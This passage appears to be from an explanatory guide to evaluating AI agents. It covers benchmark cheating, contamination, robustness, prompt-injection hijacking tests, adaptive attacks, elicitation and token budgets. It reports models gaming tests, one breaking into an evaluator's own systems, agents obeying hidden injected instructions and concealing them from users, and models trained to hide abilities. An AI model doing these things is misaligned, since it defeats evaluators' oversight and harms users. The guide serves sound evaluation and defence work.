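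Broken tasks may encourage this behaviour. In UK AISI's most striking case, a configuration error had made the test impossible, and the model tried to break into the institute's own evaluation systems. OpenAI now tests for this by giving models difficult or impossible tasks and checking whether they attack anything outside the authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public product's safeguards, did so in 48.2% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Astra's result comes from one company's test, so it is limited evidence of how the model behaves on other tasks.

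### Three estimates for one model

Cheating can make a capability impossible to measure. METR, a research organisation that tests leading AI models, reports a "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

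METR normally counts such runs as failures, and doing so gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose to over 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

The estimates differ so much partly because of how METR calculates them. It fits a curve to the model's success on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite has over 100 tasks, and the longest take people about a day. If the model passes most of the long tasks, the curve crosses 50% at a length far beyond that of any task in the suite. Leaving out the cheating runs did not solve the problem, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

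METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to state the rules, though an agent may still ignore them. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) describes how the organisation rewrote its instructions for CVE-Bench. The old version banned looking up any further details of the weakness, although a real security researcher would normally download the program's source code. The new version allows that download, bans looking up ready-made attacks and detailed analyses, and warns that crashing the server by other means will count as a failure. Rules that are too strict make capable agents look weak, so CAISI recommends including only those the evaluator intends to enforce.

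Hidden checks can catch an agent that has written its program to fit the visible tests, for example by running the program on values the agent has never seen. But OpenAI's audits show that a hidden test can fail correct work if it requires something that isn't in the instructions. Hidden checks should therefore vary the examples without adding requirements.

Restricting internet access keeps agents from finding published answers, but it may also remove help that a real user would have. CAISI found that agents used the internet mostly to install software and sometimes to read documentation. It now runs programming tests offline, while its cyber tests allow software installation and access to a list of approved sites. CAISI has to consider how much these restrictions might lower its estimate of a model's abilities, because a criminal using the model to attack a company would have the whole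 internet.

Reading transcripts can expose a shortcut that nobody thought to block, but a few spot checks are not enough. If agents cheat in 0.3% of runs, a person who reads 50 random transcripts has only a 14% chance of seeing a case. CAISI therefore has several language models read every transcript, and people check what the models flag. It started with model reviewers that flagged too much, then used the false alarms to improve their instructions. The models became more accurate when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating.

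This review takes time, which may be short before a release. For every capability result it publishes, UK AISI has people review transcripts to make sure cheating has not inflated the estimate. It claims only that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating remains undetected. Publishing transcripts lets others check them too. When someone discovered that agents could find answers in the project histories of SWE-bench, outsiders could go back through the published runs to see which scores this had affected. However, published solutions can end up in the training data of later models.

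### Counting a success that broke the rules

METR's standard practice is to count these runs as failures, and there is a good argument for it. The task was to get a result within certain limits, and the agent did not do that. If the test rewarded cheating, a developer could raise a model's score by training it to cheat better. The airline has a further reason to count them as failures, because an agent that overrides the fare rules to complete a booking costs the airline money.

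Such runs are worth reporting separately because a failure is supposed to mean that the agent could not do the task, and an agent that took a shortcut may have been able to do it properly. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, describes an experiment by Cursor, which makes a programming tool, that suggests how much counting these runs as failures can understate an agent's ability. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro, but in 63% of its successes it had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web. If both figures describe the same runs, counting every retrieval as a failure would give a score of about 32%. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model scored 73.0%, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without the shortcut. Hyrax's account is second-hand, and Cursor sells a competing model.

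In a misuse test, underestimating a system's abilities is more dangerous than overestimating them. The shortcut may also be a harmful ability in itself. An agent that crashes a server instead of stealing its data has failed the institute's task, but it could be useful to a criminal who wanted to shut a company down.

An evaluator can address both arguments by reporting three counts. Suppose an agent succeeds within the rules in 40 of 100 runs, succeeds by breaking them in 15, and fails in 45. Its score is 40% if rule-breaking counts as failure and 55% if it counts as success. Dropping the 15 rule-breaking runs gives 40 out of 85, or 47%, but this assumes the agent would have done as well on those runs as on the rest. Agents may cheat mostly on the tasks they find hardest, in which case dropping those runs makes the test easier.

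The evaluator should report 40% as the main score, with a description of the 15 runs beside it. If the decision would be the same at 40% and 55%, the evaluator can stop there. Otherwise, the evaluator has to fix the loophole and rerun those tasks.

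## Testing under changed conditions and deliberate attack

A score describes how an agent did on one set of tasks under one set of conditions. The airline's customers will word their requests differently from the test, its systems will sometimes fail, and some people will try to cheat it. An agent is robust if it keeps succeeding when the evaluator changes something that should not affect the outcome, such as the wording of a request. It generalises if it also succeeds at kinds of task its developers did not prepare it for. It is adversarially robust if it keeps succeeding when an opponent is trying to make it fail. Each property needs its own test, because an agent that handles a crashed database well may still obey an instruction a thief has hidden in a booking.

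### The same request under different conditions

Evaluators measure robustness with paired tests. The agent attempts each task in its original form and again with one thing changed, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain a difference in the results. For a customer who wants to move a flight to Saturday, the pairs might look like this:

| Change | What the evaluator alters | What the agent should do |
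|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Please move my flight to Saturday" becomes "can't do Friday any more, is Sat possible" | Reach the same outcome |
| Tool failure | The first request for the reservation times out | Try again, or tell the customer the system is down |
| Missing information | The customer leaves out the reservation number | Ask for it |
| Changed interface | The database returns dates in a new format | Reach the same outcome |

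A careless change to a test scenario can alter the correct outcome. "Cancel my flight and book another one" sounds much like "change my flight", but for a basic economy ticket, τ-bench's airline policy allows the first request and forbids the second.

If C is the success rate on the original tasks and P the rate on the changed ones, there are two ways to express the loss:

drop in percentage points = C − P

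relative drop = (C − P) / C

Suppose the airline's agent handles 80 of 100 requests correctly as first written and 72 after rewording. The drop is 8 percentage points, or 10% of the original success rate. Within that drop, 14 requests might have gone from success to failure and 6 from failure to success. Some of these 20 reversals would have happened without the rewording, since an agent's results vary between identical runs. The airline can estimate how many by running the original requests a second time.

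In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models this way on 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks, leaving out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them. They used GPT-4o to write five rewordings of each task. In other runs, they made tools fail with 20% probability, or changed the names and formats the tools used. Most models kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed or interfaces changed, but some lost much more than others when the wording changed. The researchers note that they tried only some of the changes an agent meets in real use, so models may have done well on the tool and interface tests partly because those tests were easy.

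In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models under a wider range of changes. They altered the user's message, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work, or the description of the tools. For each of these, they removed information, added irrelevant information or added false information, making 12 kinds of change. They applied each kind to 25 tasks from APEX-Agents and 25 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of work across several software applications. If removing information made a task impossible, a simulated user supplied the missing information only if the agent asked.

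Average scores fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. The drop in percentage points is more than twice as large on APEX-Agents (15.3 against 6.6), but the relative drop is larger on Toolathlon (26.4% against 21.8%). Evaluators should therefore publish both scores, C and P, so that readers can calculate either measure.

The original scores were a poor guide to robustness. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest original score but fell from 88.0 to 47.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell only from 85.5 to 80.6. Agents had trouble noticing false information when it caused no visible failure. A false description of a tool reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool, and Xu and colleagues point out that a misdescribed tool still runs without an error. They also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a changed task after passing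 the original, and found that it rarely questioned the altered information. Some of those failures may have been due to chance, because selecting runs that failed after an earlier pass also picks up ordinary variation between runs.

Success rates can miss part of the damage too. With the changes, another model, Hunyuan-3-High, used 73% more tokens per successful run on average, although the median barely moved. A few runs had become very long, and the airline would have to pay for the extra tokens.

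### Kinds of task the developers did not prepare for

While building the agent, the airline's engineers will rewrite its instructions until it passes their sample requests. Its score on those requests then partly reflects this tuning. To find out whether the agent has also improved on other kinds of requests, the airline can test it on a whole family of tasks, such as group bookings, that the engineers have never seen. Setting aside a random selection of requests is a weaker test, because a refund request in that selection may differ from one the engineers studied only in the customer's name.

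A lower score on the held-out family may just mean that group bookings are harder, so the airline also needs scores from before the engineers' work. Suppose the agent went from 60% to 84% on the familiar kinds and from 55% to 61% on group bookings. Its gain on group bookings was then 6 points, compared with 24 on the kinds the engineers were working on.

Evaluators can also generate new tasks for every test, using a program that changes the fares, dates and passengers so that memorised answers are useless. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested this approach by asking three leading models to reconstruct parts of a question that they could not infer from its meaning. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some parts correctly, perhaps because the generator's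 questions followed a pattern. Generated tasks tend to be new examples of a familiar kind, so success on them is better evidence that a model hasn't memorised the answers than that it can handle other kinds of task.

The ARC Prize Foundation designed its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark (2026) around unfamiliar tasks. Each is a small interactive game without instructions, and the agent must find out by experimenting what its actions do and how to win. People can solve all the games, so an agent's failure can't be blamed on an impossible task. A high score is good evidence that an agent, in a given scaffold, can learn the rules of a new game, but not that it could also learn an airline's rules for group bookings.

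The government institute can broaden its test by adding simulated company networks. Several networks with no layout or weaknesses in common would make a stronger test than many small variations on one network.

### Answers in the training data

A model can also do well on a test because it saw the answers in training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much this can raise scores. The researchers trained one version of a small model on 15,000 ordinary examples, and another on about 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. The second version averaged 53.27% across those benchmarks, compared with 42.47% for the first. The leaked answers raised the score on one set of competition problems from 21.67% to 40.00%, but made no difference on another.

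With access to the training data, an evaluator can search it for passages that overlap with the test. Outsiders rarely have that access, because, as *Test of Time* (2025) notes, most leading developers do not release their training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several methods that need only the model or its scores:

- Designers put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in the test files. A model that can reproduce it has probably trained on them. Developers can also search for the string and remove the files before training.
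- Evaluators rewrite the questions without changing their meaning and look for a large fall in accuracy.
- Evaluators compare questions published before the end of the model's training data with later ones, although the later ones may simply be harder.

None of these checks can prove that a model wasn't trained on the test questions. For example, if someone copied the questions to another website without the canary string, the model could have learned the answers without ever seeing the string.

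Asking models directly for the answers can give stronger evidence of leakage. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task in SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns, adjusting its approach each time. One judge model rated how much task-specific information came out, and for the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced the original repair or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Google's model did so when given only a task's identification number. The probe shows that leakage happened, but not how many points it added to each model's score.

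*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tried to measure how much of a test four base models would leak. Base models have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full, with its answer, and it appeared nowhere in the input. By this standard, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9.1% and 0.8%.

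They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first place to last, while DeepSeek's fell only from 77.95 to 76.48.

The adjusted score is a harsh estimate, because a model might have solved some leaked questions without seeing them beforehand. ERNIE's score on GSM8K falls from 91.21% to 17.21%, but the leaked questions make up four fifths of the test. These figures imply that the model answered about 92% of the leaked questions correctly and 86% of the rest, which suggests that leakage inflated its score by much less than 74 points. However, a model that can recite four fifths of a test has probably seen the other fifth too, so 86% could also be too high. Determining how good the model is at school mathematics would require new questions.

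An agent can also reveal that it knows a test's hidden rules. In one task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, the agent has to harmonise a melody for four voices. The instructions don't give the range of each voice, but the hidden checks test for it. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. It also stated hidden rules of this kind while solving 9 of 63 tasks normally, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge made these counts, so they may include lucky guesses about what a checker would test.

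A new benchmark may not test models on unfamiliar problems for long. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE as one of several programming tests whose problems are unlikely to be in models' training data. *MaxxBench* (2026) changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. *Benchleaking* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original version and 62.5% on the changed one, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. The paper suggests that developers tuned the models to DeepSWE. The changes may also have made the tasks harder, and testing both versions on programmers who had seen neither could show by how much.

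Keeping a test private prevents most leakage, but *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that scores can still be inflated in other ways. An agent may find an answer online during the run. A developer who can submit many versions of a model can also keep whichever scores best, which tunes the model to the test even though nobody there has read the questions. Secrecy also prevents outside readers from checking the test, and they found many of the faults in public benchmarks.

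### NIST's blind tests

In July 2026, NIST began the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that runs private tests for anyone who volunteers a model (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit an original dataset that nobody else can get and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit their models, and NIST runs them in a closed environment. It plans to publish each model's name and scores, with the uncertainty in those scores. Developers can't train on the data because it stays inside that environment, and NIST tests every model on the same questions with the same scorer.

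AITE's first three tests use images or video and cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. AITE launched with results from a single model. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* gave August as the start date for the first evaluations. NIST wants AITE to eventually include hundreds of datasets and tasks.

NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. A blind test on genomics can show that a model did not memorise the answers, but the airline would still have to supply its own chats to learn how the model handles bookings. Participation in AITE is also voluntary, so a developer who expects a poor result can choose not to take part.

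### Describing the attacker

"The agent resisted 99% of attacks" means little until the reader knows who was attacking. The evaluator should state the attacker's goal, access, knowledge of the system and budget. The table describes one attacker for each running example, with invented budgets.

| | Hijacking the booking agent | Getting past a model's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Have a refund sent to the attacker without the customer noticing | Get help with breaking into a company |
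| Access | Can put text in documents the agent reads | Can talk to the model through its public service |
| Knowledge | Knows what the agent can do, but not its exact instructions | Sees the replies, but not the model's reasoning |
| Budget | 150 attempts | 40 hours of an expert's time |
| Counts as success | The refund is in the database and the agent's reply gives no sign of it | An expert judges that the reply would help |

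The first attack is an indirect prompt injection, also called agent hijacking. An agent's scaffold combines the developer's instructions with emails, web pages and files in a single input, and the model may treat a sentence in that material as an instruction. This lets someone other than the airline or its customer direct the agent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* stresses that the attacker also wants to hide what happened, since most users read only the agent's final reply. A scorer that checks only the database would not detect whether the agent concealed the attack from the user.

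In a hijacking test, each scenario pairs an ordinary user task with an injection task, which is what the attacker wants done. For CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the organisation used AgentDojo, a public set of scenarios covering office work, travel, messaging and banking. It added goals such as running an untrusted program and copying all of the user's files. The attack success rate is

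attack success rate = attacks that achieve the attacker's goal / attacks tried

Across five goals, the average attack success rate was 57%. CAISI recommends also reporting the rate for each goal, because an unwanted but harmless email should not count the same as a stolen database. Running an untrusted program was one attack that often succeeded, and it could make many other attacks possible.

The attack success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times and counted it as successful if any try worked, the average rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each try had a 57% chance of success for every goal, at least one of 25 tries would almost always work, so the attacks must have failed repeatedly for some goals.

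The same system can look safe or unsafe depending on whether evaluators count successful attempts or scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on a month-long competition in which people made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. Over 60,000 attacks succeeded, or about 3.3%. If attempts were independent and each succeeded at that rate, an attacker would have a 97% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. Evaluators should say whether they are reporting the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within a stated number of attempts.

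### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

The easiest way to test a defence is to replay a list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises this practice because those attacks worked against earlier models and developers have had time to respond to them. For each of 12 published defences, the researchers instead chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it, using both people and language models as attackers. They fully or substantially broke all 12, which included misuse safeguards and defences against hidden instructions.

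CAISI found the same problem with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The model did well against AgentDojo's standard attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for that model on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, which shows that it didn't depend on the details of the tasks used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking scenarios.

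The gap is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) took the most successful attack against each of several defences and averaged the results. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% when attackers could see the results and revise their attacks. On another, adapting raised the average by 11.5 percentage points. Some defences that did best against the fixed list let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks, so an airline relying on that list could also buy the wrong defence.

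How much an adaptive test finds depends on the attacker's skill and patience. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) varied both. Fewer than 1% of attacks replayed from a public competition had succeeded against recent versions of Google's Gemini. The researchers built 100 scenarios and had 16 cooperating agents search for a successful attack on each, sharing up to 320 tries. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the agents found a successful attack.

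| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |

An evaluator with only the weaker attacker would have concluded that Gemini 4 Argon was secure, because it broke none of the scenarios. When that attacker could read Argon's reasoning, it broke 8% of them.

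The attacker's goals in this study were harmless. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record a health measurement. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals because a model may refuse a harmful action because of the harm, which would hide its willingness to obey an attacker. The success rates therefore measure how often the agent obeys the attacker rather than the chance of real damage. They also exclude the effect of the protections that Google places around its models. In a separate test on AgentDojo with those protections switched on, a similar attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 tries.

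Human attackers remain useful because they may think of attacks that an automated search misses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and every model was successfully attacked at least once. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round, so attacks collected from weak models are a poor test of a strong one.

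An adaptive test can find nothing simply because the attacker is bad at searching. *RAISED* (2026) is a rare paper that acknowledges this problem in a test of its own defence. It used an automated attacker, but the search received no signal to distinguish better attempts from worse ones. The paper therefore does not count the result as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. Running the attacker on the same agent with the defence switched off helps detect this problem. If the attacker fails there too, its failure against the defence is not evidence that the defence works.

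Tests of misuse safeguards work the same way, except that the user is the attacker and the limit is usually an expert's time. If an expert fails to break the safeguards in 40 hours, the result supports a claim about attackers with 40 hours. If the model does comply, the evaluator also has to check that its answer would help the attacker, because it may be wrong.

### Counting useful work as well

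An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so evaluators also need to report how much legitimate work the agent still does. *PromptArmor* (2025), which introduces a filter against hidden instructions, reports the attack success rate, the filter's missed attacks and false alarms, and the share of user tasks the agent completes while under attack. For the airline, such a report might look like this, with invented figures.

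| Set-up | Requests completed, no attack | Requests completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80% | 62% | 24% |
| Filter A | 77% | 74% | 4% |
| Filter B | 45% | 44% | 1% |

Filter B has the lowest attack success rate, but it stops the agent from doing almost half its normal work. Filter A reduces ordinary success by 3 points. If a failed request costs the airline $20, that reduction costs $0.60 per request. If a successful attack costs $5,000 and attacks make up a fraction f of conversations, the filter saves (0.24 − 0.04) × f × $5,000, or $1,000 × f, per request. It pays for itself once attacks reach about 6 in 10,000 conversations. An airline that sees fewer attacks today may still want the filter, because a thief who gets one refund this way is likely to try again.

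## Drawing out the most a model can do

A model that fails to break into the institute's simulated network may lack the ability, or it may have misread the instructions, lacked a tool, refused to help or run out of tokens halfway through. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do on a task. In a misuse test, its purpose is to rule out those other explanations. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have.

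METR (2024) distinguishes spurious failures, such as a refusal or a badly formatted command, from real ones. Evaluators can count a run with a spurious failure as a success, patch that one failure, or fix the cause and rerun the task. Rerunning is safest for long tasks, because a model that refused at step 3 of 32 might still have got stuck at step 10. METR's evaluators try to reduce real failures beforehand on practice tasks, but they don't correct any that remain in the final test, since that would add the evaluators' own skill to the score.

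The table lists the main methods, roughly from cheapest to most expensive for the evaluator.

| Method | What the evaluator does | Who else could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer prompts | Removes ambiguity, or asks the model to plan and divide up the task | Any user, though a novice may not know what to ask for |
| Better tools and scaffold | Adds a command line, internet access, or copies of the model that check each other's work | Anyone who can program or download someone else's scaffold |
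| More attempts | Runs the task again from the start | Anyone who can pay and can afford to fail |
| More computation per attempt | Raises the limit on tokens or reasoning | Anyone who can pay |
| A version without refusals | Gets a version from the developer that does not decline harmful requests | Someone who breaks the safeguards, or who removes the refusals from a model that anyone can download |
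| Further training | Trains the model on similar tasks | Someone with a downloadable model or a developer's training service, and the skill to use it |

UK AISI uses elicitation to represent different attackers, who vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. The criminal group in the institute's threat model could write better prompts, download a scaffold and pay for more tokens, but it probably couldn't train a model. The institute may still want to test a trained version, because someone more skilled could publish one.

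Prompts should include only advice that an attacker could give without having seen the network. For example, the evaluator can tell the model to list every machine and record the passwords it finds, but shouldn't name the machine with the weakness, because that would give away part of the answer.

### One model, two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, shows how much the scaffold can matter. The ARC Prize Foundation published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. The scores reflect how efficiently a model plays compared with people.

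ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard scaffold (ARC Prize calls it a harness), the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record when it grows long. It does this with features that OpenAI designed for its models. The table shows each score and the cost of the run, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

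| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The two published scores come from different effort settings, but at maximum effort the gap is still 36 percentage points. Astra scored higher at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it, and it cost less to run.

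OpenAI had investigated the problem about five weeks earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but the foundation's own runs with Astra support its finding.

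Scores from different scaffolds are easy to mix up. Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only the second score came from the Standard scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet made this comparison in its own coverage. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard scaffold.

A scaffold built for a particular model doesn't always help. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared METR's default scaffolds with the programming tools that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models. Neither tool lengthened the time horizon of the two models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A simple scaffold may be enough if it keeps the information the model needs, but evaluators have to try alternatives to find out.

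### More attempts

The formula for the criminal group's ten attacks applies to any number of independent attempts, k. If each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on each independent attempt with probability p = 0.05, its chance of succeeding at least once in k = 50 attempts is 92%. An evaluator who tried once would probably record a failure on a task that an attacker would probably complete within 50 tries.

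The formula can badly overstate the danger when attempts are not independent. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts on average across 100 company networks. The formula assumes that it has a 5% chance on every network. But if half the networks are immune and the model breaks into the others 10% of the time, 50 attempts on a random network have only a 50% chance of success. If the model always breaks into five networks and never into the rest, the chance stays at 5% however often it tries. Repeating each task and counting how many the model solves at least once is therefore better than putting an average success rate into the formula.

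The formula also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. Someone who steals a database knows the attack worked, but someone with 50 different answers to a hard chemistry question may not know which one is right. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well agents organise scattered information, using the answer key to pick the best of three runs raised the average score by 4.5 points. Without the key, combining the runs by consensus lowered the score by 0.2 points, and a majority vote raised it by 0.5.

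The same problem arises when a model can submit several answers within one run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* let models keep submitting answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. This raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. Even the smaller gain counts correct answers that a model later replaced with wrong ones. Evaluators should tell a model whether its answers are correct only if a real user would find out too, for example by running a program to see whether it works.

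Finally, an attacker may get only one try. A failed break-in can set off an alarm and lead the company to change its passwords, whereas the simulated network resets after every run. For such an attacker, the success rate on the first attempt matters most.

### More computation in each attempt

Most agent tests stop a run after a fixed number of tokens or steps. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports a study with the security company Irregular on whether these limits hide what models can do in cyber tests. UK AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private tasks, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns on its own tasks. Recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

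Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so further gains became more expensive. A run at the 50-million limit still cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. A criminal group could easily afford fifty such runs, which would cost around $500. The samples were too small to give precise success rates, and the study covered only cyber tasks.

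*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* extended the work to other fields. It tested six models on five benchmarks, with the same simple scaffold and ten runs per task. The table shows the average gain from raising the limit beyond what published tests typically allow.

| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Limit in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
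| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the software benchmarks are small partly because their usual token limits were already high. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%, according to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026). Scores on HealthBench barely improved even with a budget hundreds of times larger, perhaps because the model had no way to check its answers. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems.

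Evaluators can also divide a fixed budget among several shorter attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long attempt succeeded 41.7% of the time, while at least one of ten shorter attempts succeeded 60.6% of the time with the same total number of tokens. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts, perhaps because a hard proof needs long, uninterrupted work.

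### How the budget changes the trend

A token limit can also make progress look slower than it is. UK AISI studied 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. The fit is loose, but it means that a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which is where newer models would otherwise show their advantage.

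UK AISI measured this effect with a time horizon like METR's, but set at 80% success instead of 50%. For the leading models on its cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Across models released over the previous year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

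To judge whether a limit is high enough, evaluators can look at how much the last doubling of the budget added. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* converts this into the gain expected from a tenfold increase:

gain per tenfold increase = (success rate at the limit − success rate at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

If a model succeeds in 40% of runs at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million, its success rate is rising by about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens (3/log₁₀ 2). The study treats a curve as flat when this figure falls below 1. By that standard, all ten models on UK AISI's short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores were lower bounds. Even a flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its ceiling, because a different scaffold might raise its score.

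Irregular suggests also looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In an invented example, 100 runs produce 2 successes for $100 at a low limit, 20 for $400 at a medium limit and 25 for $1,000 at a high one. The cost per success falls from $50 to $20 and then rises to $40. An attacker short of money would use the medium limit, but an evaluator looking for the model's ceiling should still pay for the high one, because some tasks may be solvable only in a long run.

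### Without refusals, and with further training

Careful prompting can get around some refusals, but a model may still hold back in ways that are hard to see in the results. Developers can avoid this by giving evaluators a "helpful-only" version, which tries to follow every request. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post on good practice, recommends that developers give outside evaluators at least this version, with no filters on its inputs or outputs, and ideally the ability to train it further. Testing this version shows what someone could do with the model after defeating its safeguards.

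Further training sometimes reveals abilities that prompting can't. For *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide abilities unless the user supplied a password, then tried to draw out those abilities without it. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but on programming tasks, only further training worked on the models trained to hide their abilities most robustly. Better prompts alone may also fail to reveal what a model can do if it deliberately underperforms on a test.

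Training can also teach a model something it couldn't do before. If a few dozen examples produce a large improvement, the model probably had most of the ability already, but if the improvement takes tens of thousands, the training may have taught it the ability. This distinction matters less when the attacker in the threat model could do the same training.

### Tuning without inflating the score

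Evaluators who try many prompts and report the best score will overstate what the model can do. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true success rate of 30%, and the evaluator tries each on the same 50 tasks. If the results are independent, the best prompt will score about 42% on average through luck.

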